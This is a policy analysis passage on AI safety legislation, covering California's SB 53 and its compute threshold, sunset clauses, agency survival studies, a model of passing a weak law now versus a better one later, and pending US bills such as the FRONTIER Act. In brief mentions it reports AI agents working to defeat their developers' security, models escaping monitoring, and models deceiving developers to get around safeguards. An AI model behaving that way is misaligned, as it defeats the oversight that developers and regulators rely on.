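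Newsom then began restoring some of what the state had given up. In September 2026 he signed SB 813, which sets up a system of independent organizations to assess AI models, and a second law creating a register of AI auditors. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) followed, citing apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons, as well as AI agents that had worked to defeat their developers' security. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed.

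In November, a state report written with advice from four outside experts went further. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), it recommended that the state set safety standards itself, require independent testing during training and after release, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. It also proposed a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) put the shutdown power in its headline. Two years earlier, SB 1047 would have required developers to keep the ability to shut down their models, but it would not have given the state a general power to order a shutdown.

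This does not prove that Newsom should have signed SB 1047, because companies fought the bill hard and might have challenged it in court or worked to get it amended, as happened in Colorado. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so California had a working law to strengthen when the incidents came. Singer and his co-authors, several of whom advised on California's approach, call SB 53 a first step that "will not, and should not, be the final chapter".

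### Why laws count computing operations

A compute threshold is the number of additions and multiplications used to train a model above which a rule applies. SB 53 sets it at 10^26, the same figure as SB 1047 and President Biden's 2023 order. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25, and a model above that figure is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which triggers duties to test for serious risks and report incidents.

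Drafters would rather regulate dangerous capabilities directly, but nobody can measure those before a model exists, and tests of finished models are still unreliable. Computing is easy to work out in advance. For a language model, a common estimate is

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model that each step of training uses, and D is the number of word fragments in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion word fragments takes about 9 × 10^25 operations. It would be just below California's line and nine times above the EU's.

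The count also rises with the cost of training. A university or a small company can't afford 10^26 operations, so the threshold spares them the paperwork without a separate exemption. At the time, models trained with more computing were also generally more capable. California still values these practical advantages. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must consider when it reviews the law's definitions, including their simplicity, whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

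### How the thresholds aged

The Carnegie Endowment (October 2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models, including some from OpenAI and xAI, had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. It expected other major labs to exceed that threshold soon, and warned that more efficient training could produce risky models below it. The second prediction has held up better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

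A little arithmetic shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose better methods divide the computing needed for a given capability by *g* every year. After *t* years, a capability that once took C operations takes

C / g^t

If *g* is 3, a capability that took 10^26 operations in late 2023 takes about 3.7 × 10^24 three years later, which is below even the EU's threshold. Setting a threshold ten times lower keeps it useful for only about two more years, because 3^2.1 is about 10. The value of 3 is illustrative, and faster progress would shorten this time.

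Drafters wanted the threshold to pick out the leading models of the day, so it did not need to mark a fixed level of capability. It would have kept picking them out if every leading developer had kept increasing its computing fast enough, but Kaplan's disclosure shows that one of the most important companies had failed to do this within a year of SB 53 taking effect.

Some of SB 53's protection survives. The law counts later rounds of training toward its computing threshold, so a model can cross the threshold after its initial training. It also defines a frontier developer as any company that has trained at least one model above the threshold, and some duties, such as protecting whistleblowers, apply to the company as a whole. But the duty to publish a transparency report applies only to models above the threshold, according to a summary in the National Law Review. A company can therefore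 release one of the world's best models without having to publish a report on it, if the model falls below the threshold. Anthropic publishes long safety documents anyway, but the law was meant to end the reliance on companies' goodwill.

Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the computing behind Claude models had usually been too high. This undermines one of the threshold's supposed strengths, because if informed outsiders misjudge whether a model exceeds it, a regulator has to rely on the developer's own figure or have the power to inspect the developer's records.

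Replacing the measure would bring other problems. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies pace their work by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan replied that later training can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. In his example, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities. A limit on loss alone could also push developers to do more of this later training, which carries its own safety risks.

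Kaplan would instead combine tests of what finished models can do, how well they can escape monitoring, and AI's share of the work of building new models. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal work. This approach is closer to what the public cares about, but it would be much harder to write into a statute. A developer couldn't know before training whether the law would apply, and a company with a lot at stake would have reason to dispute every test.

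A simpler alternative is a threshold based on spending. The Reason Foundation describes a Michigan bill that would cover any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. Such a rule would keep covering large developers however efficient their training becomes, but it could still miss a cheaply trained model from a smaller company. Carnegie gave DeepSeek as an example of a gap in the 10^26 rule, because its models fell below the threshold even though CAISI found them far easier to hijack than leading American models.

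### Who can change the number?

An outdated threshold does less harm if officials can correct it quickly. The three laws differ sharply on this.

| | Can officials change the figure? | Can they cover a model below it? | Used by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, by a Commission act that Parliament or the Council can block | Yes, on other evidence of its capabilities | No known change to the figure |
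| SB 53 | No, they can only advise the legislature | No | First advice due by 1 January 2027 |
| SB 1047 | Yes, by yearly regulation | No | Never became law |

The EU's version is the most flexible. Besides changing the figure, the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 if it is capable enough on other measures, such as test results or the number of users. A provider above the line can argue that its model does not deserve the label. But the power to update the figure helps only if the Commission uses it, and none of the 47 introductory paragraphs explaining the July 2026 regulation's changes mentions the compute threshold. The EU's figure probably still covers most leading models, so the Commission has had less reason than California to act.

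The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* makes the Department of Technology's first recommendations due on 1 January 2027. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have set the same date for a state agency to issue a regulation updating the definition of a covered model, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. Officials could therefore have been issuing a binding new threshold less than a month after Kaplan's disclosure, but under SB 53 they will instead send the legislature a report that it doesn't have to act on.

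SB 1047 was rigid about training costs. The bill text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have let the agency set the threshold for the number of operations, but it fixed minimum training costs in dollars that rose only with inflation. An efficient model that cost $60 million to train would have stayed outside the law whatever number the agency chose.

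Removing the attorney general's power over definitions was one of the less visible concessions in SB 53, and it may turn out to be among the most damaging. Companies reasonably objected that an elected prosecutor could have used the power to extend the law to firms that legislators never meant to cover. An official hostile to the law could also use such a power to raise the threshold until the law covered nobody. A legislature could guard against this by letting officials lower the threshold on their own but requiring a vote to raise it. That would strengthen the companies' objection, and they would probably ask for something in return.

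### Do changes improve a law or wear it down?

Europe had good reasons to delay and amend its AI Act. If the high-risk duties had begun in August 2026, companies would have had to obey rules before the standards explaining them were finished, and some countries would have had no authority ready to enforce them. Most companies would have guessed at what the rules required or ignored them. The EU also strengthened the act through the amendments. It banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, a problem that had grown since the original negotiations. It gave the AI Office sole authority over many products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, including the power to inspect and fine.

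The same regulation also cut back the act's requirements. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to use it, and now they need only take steps to support such learning. The regulation also moved AI in industrial machinery out of the act's main requirements and into a separate law on machines, for which the Commission still has to write the details. None of these changes was necessary to give the standards bodies more time, but a missed deadline gives a law's opponents a respectable reason to bring it back before legislators.

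Which side gains when a law is reopened seems to depend mostly on recent events. The EU reopened its AI Act when European leaders were worried about falling behind the US and China, and most of the changes reduced companies' obligations. California's negotiators made concessions in the late summer of 2025, when frontier AI had caused few public scares. A year later, after a run of incidents, the same governor was asking for powers that neither of the earlier bills contained. Sponsors can't control when incidents happen, so a law that must return to the legislature on a fixed date may be strengthened or weakened depending on the political mood that year.

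Legislators changed Colorado's act and the EU's high-risk duties before either had applied to anyone. They therefore based the delays on forecasts of cost rather than evidence of how the rules worked, and the delays postponed that evidence. Rules already in force can supply it, and Singer and colleagues see this as a main purpose of SB 53.

California will soon test how well this works. Just as term-limited Governor Newsom leaves office in January 2027, the state's Department of Technology has to recommend whether to keep the 10^26 figure. A new governor and legislature will decide what to do with that advice and the November recommendations.

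## Can a body be founded quickly and corrected later?

California is correcting its AI law after passing it. Other founders have planned for correction from the start by separating the decision to create an institution from the slower work of designing its rules. They can leave the rules to the new body, put an expiry date on the law, draft the law before anyone is willing to pass it, or build expertise before granting any powers.

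### Leaving the rules to the new body

A legislature can pass a short statute that creates a regulator, gives it a purpose and requires it to write the technical rules. Legislators then have less to agree on, and the regulator can change a rule later without a new law.

In 1966, Congress passed a law creating a car safety agency, less than a year after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* accused carmakers of neglecting safety. The law required the agency to set practicable, objective standards that met the need for safety. The agency issued its first 20 standards within five months, mostly by adapting existing ones.

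Its more ambitious rules met much more resistance. In 1970 the agency first required cars to protect people automatically in a crash, for example with airbags. Carmakers sued, later administrations delayed and rewrote the rule, and the Reagan administration cancelled it in 1981. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the agency had not given good enough reasons for cancelling it. Airbags became compulsory in all new cars only in the late 1990s, after Congress wrote the requirement into law. The short act had moved the argument from Congress to the agency and the courts, so a new administration could undo a rule without getting Congress to repeal the act.

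American courts now give agencies less room to interpret the statutes they enforce. From 1984, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice known as Chevron deference. The Supreme Court ended this practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. The Court also expects clear authorization from Congress before an agency settles a question of great economic and political importance. A regulator that tried to stop a model's release under a general duty to "promote AI safety" would probably lose in court.

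Congress can still delegate power to agencies. In 2025 the Court upheld a broad delegation over telephone subsidies, and under *Loper Bright* Congress can expressly let an agency define a term. A short AI law could therefore let the regulator define "frontier model", while listing the factors it must weigh and the orders it may give. Drafting those clauses depends more on good lawyers than on having years to do it.

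Winter and Bullock want a regulator to write this definition because it can update its own rules faster than a legislature can amend a law. Earlier versions of California's SB 1047 were closer to this approach, and they think legislators added the fixed training cost to reassure start-ups. They concede that agencies answer less directly to voters. They also cite the EU's AI Act as an example of putting the wrong thing in statute. The act leaves much of the definition of its most dangerous category to officials, but it applies to models rather than to the companies that make them, so it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one.

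### Expiry dates and compulsory reviews

A law with a sunset clause ends on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) points out that such a law differs from a permanent one only in what happens if legislators do nothing. He recommends temporary laws for newly recognized risks, because first judgements about them are often wrong. By the renewal date, legislators should know more and be less frightened.

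A temporary law is probably easier to pass, but its supporters have to pass it again. Suppose that enacting a permanent law takes 100 units of political effort, that enacting or renewing a temporary one takes 60, and that politicians discount future effort by 10% a year. A temporary law with one renewal after *k* years then costs

60 + 60 × 0.9^k

That comes to about 95 units if the renewal falls after five years, and 104 if it falls after three. The inputs are invented, but the example shows why very short terms tend to be a poor choice. Gersen adds that supporters also put effort into defending a law between votes. A short-term law needs less defending because its opponents can wait for the next vote.

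The same discounting applies to a law's defenders. If an AI law is worth 1 a year to an audit firm, a permanent law is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, while a law that expires after five years is worth only about 4.1. With the expiring law, the firm will invest less in testing tools and have less reason to fight for the law.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a discouraging example of a sunset clause. It protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats with the government or each other. Congress set it to expire after ten years, partly so that legislators would revisit and update it.

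The act expired on 30 September 2025. Six weeks later, the law that ended a government shutdown restored it until 30 January 2026 (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*). It lapsed again for a few days before Congress extended it to 30 September 2026 without changing anything else. A stopgap bill then moved the expiry to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

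Almost everyone involved wants a long renewal. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin will push for ‘long-term’ reauthorization of key cyber data-sharing law* (2026) reported that the White House wanted one, and a House committee voted for one unanimously. But Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked it. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that he wants the bill to also restrict the government's contacts with social media companies. The expiry date gave him a bargaining tool that he would not have had over a permanent law.

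The lapses seem to have done less damage than some people feared. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* had warned that sharing between private companies might collapse. CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) found that it slowed instead, partly because companies consulted lawyers more before sharing. ("CISA" here is the act and is unrelated to CAISI.) Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share such information, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers.

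The sunset clause also failed at its main purpose. CNAS argues that in ten years it has produced uncertainty but no reliable reform. Daniel would like the act's definitions updated for AI, but the debate has been about whether to renew the act at all.

Kysar (2011) disagrees with Gersen more generally and argues that sunset clauses do not tend to give legislators better information or more flexibility. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* (Oh, 2015) suggests one reason. In its model, renewal depends much less on the merits of the temporary law than on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would apply if it lapsed. Opponents of a temporary AI safety law can easily accept a lapse that would leave no federal rules.

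A sunset clause also lets legislators end an institution without voting against it. Congress ended the independent counsels, who investigated senior officials under a temporary 1978 law, by letting the law expire in 1999. Alexander Hamilton expected the opposite effect when he defended the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding, which he thought would force a public vote each time.

A compulsory review carries less risk, because the law stays in force whatever the reviewers conclude. In 2010, Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen surveyed about 30 US health, safety and environmental programmes for what they called planned adaptation, which means both revising rules when knowledge improves and taking steps to produce that knowledge. Only a handful did both.

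In the best-known case, the Environmental Protection Agency has had to review its limits for common air pollutants every five years since 1977, with advice from outside scientists. These reviews led to a separate limit for fine particles in 1997 and tighter ones later. But the agency has often missed the deadline, and it set the 1997 limit after the American Lung Association won a court order.

The question that reviewers have to answer can also influence the result. Gersen describes a law that favours deregulation by making the Federal Communications Commission check every two years whether competition has made its telecommunications rules unnecessary. An AI law could instead require reviewers to check whether its rules still cover the most capable models. Reviews also take work. Starting in 1976, about half of the US states passed general sunset laws that made agencies justify their existence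 periodically, but enthusiasm faded quickly because the reviews were expensive and their benefits uncertain.

### Drafting in advance and enacting in a crisis

Whittlestone advises preparing blueprints for rules that no government would currently pass. This has a famous precedent in American drug law. In 1933 federal officials drafted a replacement for the weak food and drug law of 1906, and Senator Royal Copeland introduced it. Medicine makers and newspapers that relied on their advertising fought the bill. Successive versions failed or stalled for more than four years.

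In the autumn of 1937 a Tennessee company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of an antibacterial drug, without testing its safety. The solvent was poisonous, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. The 1906 law did not require safety tests. Officials could seize the medicine only because its label was false. An "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol, and this one did not. Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following June.

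Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin argue in their 2007 article "Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation" that the response to the deaths depended partly on how officials and reformers presented them to Congress. The officials also had a bill ready, but the 1933 draft did not include the act's most important clause, which made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Supporters added that clause after the deaths. Because the routine parts of the bill were already finished, they could concentrate on the gap that the disaster had exposed.

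This method can also produce bad law if the draft has little to do with the disaster, as Romano argues happened with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The 1938 clause did better because it dealt directly with what had gone wrong. People who draft AI bills in advance could write separate modules, for example on stolen models, biological weapons and AI agents that escape control, so that legislators can enact only those that fit the event.

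The method also depends on a disaster large enough to make legislators act and small enough to recover from. A hundred deaths were enough in 1937. The first serious AI disaster may not be of a similar size, so having a finished draft is a poor reason to postpone whatever a legislature would pass today.

### Building capacity before authority

Winter and Bullock propose that governments avoid restrictive AI rules for now and spend heavily on being able to write good ones later, an approach they call radical optionality. Governments would protect whistleblowers, pay for testing by government and independent experts, and require developers to report to them. Outside audits would follow once the reporting requirements worked.

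They argue that this preparation requires little compared with what is at stake, and they would support a measure even if it had a 95% chance of being wasted. They also think the burden on companies would be slight. They estimate that the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

The US tried something similar with big business. In 1903 Congress created the Bureau of Corporations, which could demand information from companies but not prohibit anything. Its 1906 report on Standard Oil's secret deals with railways helped the government's case against the company, which the Supreme Court broke up in 1911. The Federal Trade Commission, which Congress set up in 1914, took over the bureau and its experienced investigators.

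That success took more than a decade, and the bureau had a weakness that CAISI shares: an office that only gathers information is of little use if its superiors can withhold it. The bureau's findings went to the president, who decided what to publish, and Theodore Roosevelt used the bureau partly to reach friendly understandings with companies he considered cooperative.

Building a body's capacity also does not give it authority. Congress has to pass a second law, which needs its own policy window, and companies that welcomed a testing office may oppose a regulator. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost without limit on this preparation, whereas Congress gave CAISI $10 million. Still, capacity makes it easier to draft a law in advance. The people who wrote the 1933 drug bill, for example, already enforced the old law and knew its gaps.

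### Planning for an unwilling executive

All four methods work badly if the executive does not want to carry out the law. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that AI law should keep working under a hostile administration, just as a well-designed aeroplane can still land after losing an engine. It concludes that Congress should spread powers and expertise beyond the executive branch.

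Asterisk's best example is the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act. An employee who suffered retaliation for reporting a danger would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department had not issued a final decision within 180 days, the employee could take the case to federal court. A hostile department could therefore delay the case but could not stop it by refusing to decide, although Asterisk admits that the department could still rush out a badly reasoned decision.

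Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has let whistleblowers take their cases to federal court if the Department of Labor hasn't issued a final decision within 180 days. The law professor Richard Moberly found that in the first three years, employees won fewer than 4% of the cases that the department's investigators decided. A route around the department was worth having, though it doesn't guarantee that employees will win in court.

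Asterisk also proposes that Congress revive the Office of Technology Assessment or create a similar body, and fund technical help for state attorneys general through the Federal Trade Commission. The second idea looks weaker since *Trump v. Slaughter*, because the president can now dismiss the commissioners who would control that help. A network run by the states would be safer. Asterisk acknowledges that dispersing power would also slow down a future administration with good policies.

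### Do agencies that adapt last longer?

Founders who plan to correct a body later need to know whether such changes put it at risk. Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016), in *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, followed 142 independent US agencies from 1933 to 2011, 74 of which had ended by 2011. They used the government's official directory to record each time an agency added a purpose to its mission or dropped one. Forty-two agencies never changed their mission, while 13 changed it at least 20 times.

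Changing the mission had no clear effect on survival overall. The timing did seem to matter, once they compared each change with the dates of new laws affecting the agency:

| Circumstance | Risk of ending multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Mission changed two years before a new law | 4.1 |
| Mission changed one year before | 7.4 |
| Mission changed one year after | 0.2 (not clearly significant) |
| Mission changed two years after | 0.1 |
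| Agency founded with an expiry date or other temporary design | 2.5 to 2.8 |
| Agency in the smallest quarter by budget | 3.1 to 3.3 |

Boin and colleagues conclude that agencies do best when they wait for legislators to act and then follow. They suggest that when an agency changes its mission unprompted, it attracts political attention and makes people think something is wrong. But the change could also be a symptom of existing problems, because an agency already in trouble has more reason to look for a new purpose. The largest multipliers also rest on little data, since only about 50 of the 4,885 yearly observations involved a change in the year before a new law.

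The benefit of a statute is also larger in this study than in some of the earlier research. An agency's risk of ending rose by about 57% with each step down from a statute to a reorganization plan, an executive order and a departmental order. Three steps would nearly quadruple the risk. CAISI began at the departmental level, although it is not an independent agency of the kind in the sample.

A quickly founded AI body should probably ask Congress to widen its mission before it moves into new areas. These results do not count against updating technical rules, because a body can rewrite its tests every month without changing its mission.

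### Making correction easier than reversal

The main difficulty is that officials who can correct a rule can usually also make it ineffective. Requiring a new law for every change would stop hostile officials from doing this, but it would also stop competent ones from fixing mistakes.

A one-way rule, which lets officials tighten a requirement but not loosen it, would suit a compute threshold. American law has applied such a rule to household appliances since 1987. In 2001 the Energy Department issued a stricter efficiency standard for air conditioners, and the next administration replaced it with a weaker one. A federal appeals court ruled in 2004 that the change was illegal, and the stricter standard took effect in 2006.

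The rule does not bind Congress, which can cancel a recent regulation by simple majorities in both chambers if the president agrees, as it did for several appliance rules in 2025. That is roughly how the division should work, because elected members had to vote for the reversal. A harder problem arises when an official tightens a requirement too far by mistake and then cannot undo it. A statute could make each tightening expire after two years unless the legislature confirms it, while keeping the underlying duty permanent.

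A one-way rule also doesn't force an official to tighten anything, and a fixed compute threshold gets weaker every year as training becomes more efficient. Congress faced a similar problem in 1984, when it distrusted the Environmental Protection Agency's leaders. It set a series of deadlines for the agency to issue treatment standards for hazardous waste. If the agency missed one, companies would be banned from putting the untreated waste covered by that deadline in the ground. The agency had missed most of its other deadlines but largely met these, because the waste companies needed the standards too.

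An AI law could use the same approach by making the threshold fall automatically unless the regulator publishes reasons to stop it. If it fell by a factor of three each year, a threshold of 10^26 would be about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. A hostile regulator would have to act openly to keep the law from covering more models. However, the drafters might guess the wrong rate, and the law would need a minimum spending level to avoid covering universities. Legislators must also be willing to let the default take effect, or they will postpone it, as the EU did with its duties for high-risk systems.

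Sponsors can also choose which part of a law expires. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a June draft that would have blocked state laws on AI development for only three years. If Congress then did nothing, the states would regain their powers, and companies that wanted a single national rule would have to bargain for it again. If the safety duties expired instead, their supporters would have to bargain to renew them.

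Congress can also make its own corrections easier. Kysar (2019), in *Dynamic Legislation*, describes laws that simplify later changes, including through procedures that remove the threat of a filibuster. An AI statute could guarantee a simple-majority vote, without amendments, on the regulator's proposed changes to definitions, and leave repeal to the ordinary process. If the duty itself turned out to be the mistake, its critics would normally have to repeal it through that slower process, although a determined majority could still get around this limit because each chamber can change its own rules.

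## When is a flawed body now worth more than a better one later?

Sponsors who plan to correct a law later still have to decide whether the first version is good enough to pass. That depends on how much better a later law would be, how likely it is to pass, and what could go wrong in the meantime. A short calculation can only illustrate how these factors trade off, because nobody can measure most of its inputs.

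### A simple model

Suppose that a quickly founded body provides q0 units of protection in every year it exists, and that its hazard rate is h0. Later protection is worth less than earlier protection, at a rate of r a year, perhaps because the most dangerous years will come soon. Over all future years, the body is worth

q0 / (r + h0)

A better body provides q1 units a year and has a hazard rate of h1. It starts only after d years, and only if the policy window is still open by then, which has a probability of w. Its value today is

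w × e^(−rd) × q1 / (r + h1)

where e^(−rd) is the share of the value that survives the delay. Acting now is the better choice when

q0 / q1 > w × e^(−rd) × (r + h0) / (r + h1)

Suppose the executive could set up an office now, or Congress could put a better one in statute two years later. The fifteen-year survival estimates for American agencies imply average hazard rates of about 0.066 a year for executive agencies and 0.045 for statutory ones. If r is 0.10, then e^(−rd) is 0.82 and the last fraction is 1.14, so the right-hand side is 0.94 × w. If the window has a 50% chance of staying open, the quick office is the better choice when it has more than 47% of the later one's quality. If the chance is 90%, it needs more than 84%.

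| Choice | Quality needed if the window has a 50% chance of staying open | Quality needed at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Executive office now, or a statute in two years | 47% | 84% |
| Statute now, or a better statute in two years | 41% | 74% |
| Two statutes, with r at 0.30 | 27% | 49% |
| Two statutes, but the early one does nothing for two years | 55% | 98% |

A Congress choosing between two statutes can assume similar hazard rates for both, which slightly lowers the bar for the early one. People who expect the most dangerous years to come soon should use a higher r. At r = 0.30, they should accept an early law about half as good as the later one, even when the window is very likely to stay open. The bar rises if the early law achieves nothing for two years because the officials in charge oppose it, since passing it early then only insures against the window closing.

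Delays of a few months do much less harm. If the law still has a 98% chance of passing after three more months of drafting, the delay is worth it for an improvement of about 5% in the body. Fixing a bad appointment clause could easily be worth more than that.

### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that founding the quick body rules out the better one. If an early law did some good and left the chance of a better law unchanged, acting now would always be better, however weak the early law was. So it matters how much the early law reduces that chance. Suppose an early statute has 40% of the later law's quality, and the better law has a 90% chance of passing if nobody acts now. According to the table, waiting is better, because 40% is well below the 74% threshold. But if the better law can replace the early one, waiting is better only if the early law would cut the better law's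 chances from 90% to below about 65%.

Some early bodies have helped. The Bureau of Corporations supplied the Federal Trade Commission with investigators, and a year of experience with disclosure rules preceded the Securities and Exchange Commission. But an AI office could also make legislators think the problem is solved, a danger the North Carolina study raised but could not measure. An early law probably does most to block a later one when it gives powerful companies what they wanted, because they then have no reason to bargain again.

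A body set up quickly can also do net harm, in which case q0 is negative and no discount rate can justify creating it. It might reassure the public without testing much, or its founding law might displace state rules that were working. Officials who oppose the body may also do more harm than if they left it idle. They can write weak first rules, hire unsuitable people and approve auditors who never object to anything, all of which their successors then have to undo.

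The chance that the window stays open is the hardest input to estimate. In mid-September 2026, reporters described the window before the November elections as essentially shut. Seven weeks later, the elections had opened a new one. Sponsors have a reason to say time is running out, and opponents have a reason to say there is plenty.

### How the 2026 election changed the timing

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) write in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that the party takes control on 3 January 2027 and gains the power to subpoena witnesses and documents. According to a letter from Sen. Hickenlooper's office (2026), the party will hold up to 56 of the 100 seats in the new Senate, after wins in states such as Kansas, Mississippi and Texas.

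That is a large majority, but President Trump can veto bills until his term ends in January 2029. With 56 seats, Democrats would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster and eleven to override a veto, which would also take about 290 votes in the House. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects "stiff opposition" from the administration. Any new AI office would also work under Trump's direction for its first year or two, and since *Trump v. Slaughter* he could probably dismiss its leaders at will.

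Bills also lapse if they have not become law when the new Congress begins on 3 January, and their sponsors then have to reintroduce them and get them through committee again. The old Congress had not moved quickly. On 16 September, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, announced an appeal to House leaders. The next day, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

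Senior Democrats now want to act fast. In a letter dated 19 November, Hickenlooper asked the two candidates for majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, for a "day-one plan" on AI, covering outside evaluation of models, cyberattacks and biological risks. He also suggested that the party consider banning recursive self-improvement. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026) quotes Van Hollen's reply, which called for "enforceable guardrails today" alongside work on a long-term framework. His plan included compulsory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create. Schumer seems to have held off the challenge, since he announced the party's leadership for the new Senate on 3 December (Senate Democratic Caucus, *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress*,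 2026).

Enthusiasm for legislation can also slow a bill down. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) describes plans for bills on both data centres and AI systems, which will compete for the same committee time. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats were still debating how to set rules quickly. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, who would normally become its chair, has her own framework for catastrophic AI risks. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that she published it the same day a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers.

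For a sponsor in early 2027, "later" mostly means 2029. Until then the same president has to sign any bill, so the terms on offer may not improve much. After that, they could get much better or much worse. The model's two-year delay fits this choice quite well. Assuming a 90% chance of a friendly president and Congress in 2029 would be very optimistic.

### The bills waiting for the new Congress

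None of the main AI safety bills had become law by early December 2026. They had reached different stages, and they differ in how much they would require an unwilling executive to do.

| | CAISI bill | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage reached | Approved in committee, June 2026 | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act in July | Sent to committee in July, revision announced in November |
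| Who would run it | CAISI, inside NIST | CAISI, under a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary | A new Under Secretary, appointed by the Commerce Secretary |
| Power over developers | None | Fines of up to $1 million a day | Fines of up to $1 million a day per violation, and emergency orders |
| Means of correction | CAISI can rewrite its guidance | Block on state laws expires after three years | Officials can write new rules but can only raise the thresholds |
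| Likely defenders | Companies that use its tests, members of both parties | CAISI's supporters, companies that want one national rule | Verification firms, state attorneys general, some large developers |

The quickest option is to put CAISI in statute through a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The House Science Committee, which appears to list the bill as *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act*, approved it unanimously on 25 June. It would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice the 2026 appropriation. Obernolte called this "insufficient", Roll Call reported, and proposed $100 million. He also proposed removing a cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire. He withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right figures, and the committee's chairman promised to work on the funding later.

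The bill has a good chance of surviving because it requires little. CAISI already has staff, it would gain no power to fine companies, and its guidance would stay easy to update. Its funding would be less secure, because the bill would only authorize spending and Congress would still have to vote the funds each year. Codification alone wouldn't have prevented most of CAISI's troubles in 2026. A duty to publish test results by a fixed date would help more and add only a few lines to the bill.

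On 4 June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a much bigger proposal, a 269-page draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that covered frontier safety, research and the effects of AI on work. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have had to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally might evade their oversight. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as one of death or injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. In exchange, it would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years.

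**The FRONTIER Act.** Seven weeks later, Obernolte, Trahan and four other House members from both parties introduced the core of the draft as a bill. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online commentary on the bill, considered that fast for Congress on any subject. Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three levels of duties:

- A company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report when it releases such a model, and must report critical safety incidents.
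- A company that also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development must publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly independent audit.
- A company with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending must also hire an independent verification organization, a private firm licensed by the government, to assess continuously whether its precautions are good enough.

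*The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) improves on the June draft by counting spending as well as revenue toward its threshold, since a laboratory can train very dangerous models before it earns much. It counts the spending however the company records it in its accounts, which makes the threshold harder to dodge. Its list of reportable incidents is broader than the one in California's SB 53. Even if nobody has been hurt, the list covers loss of control, as well as a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

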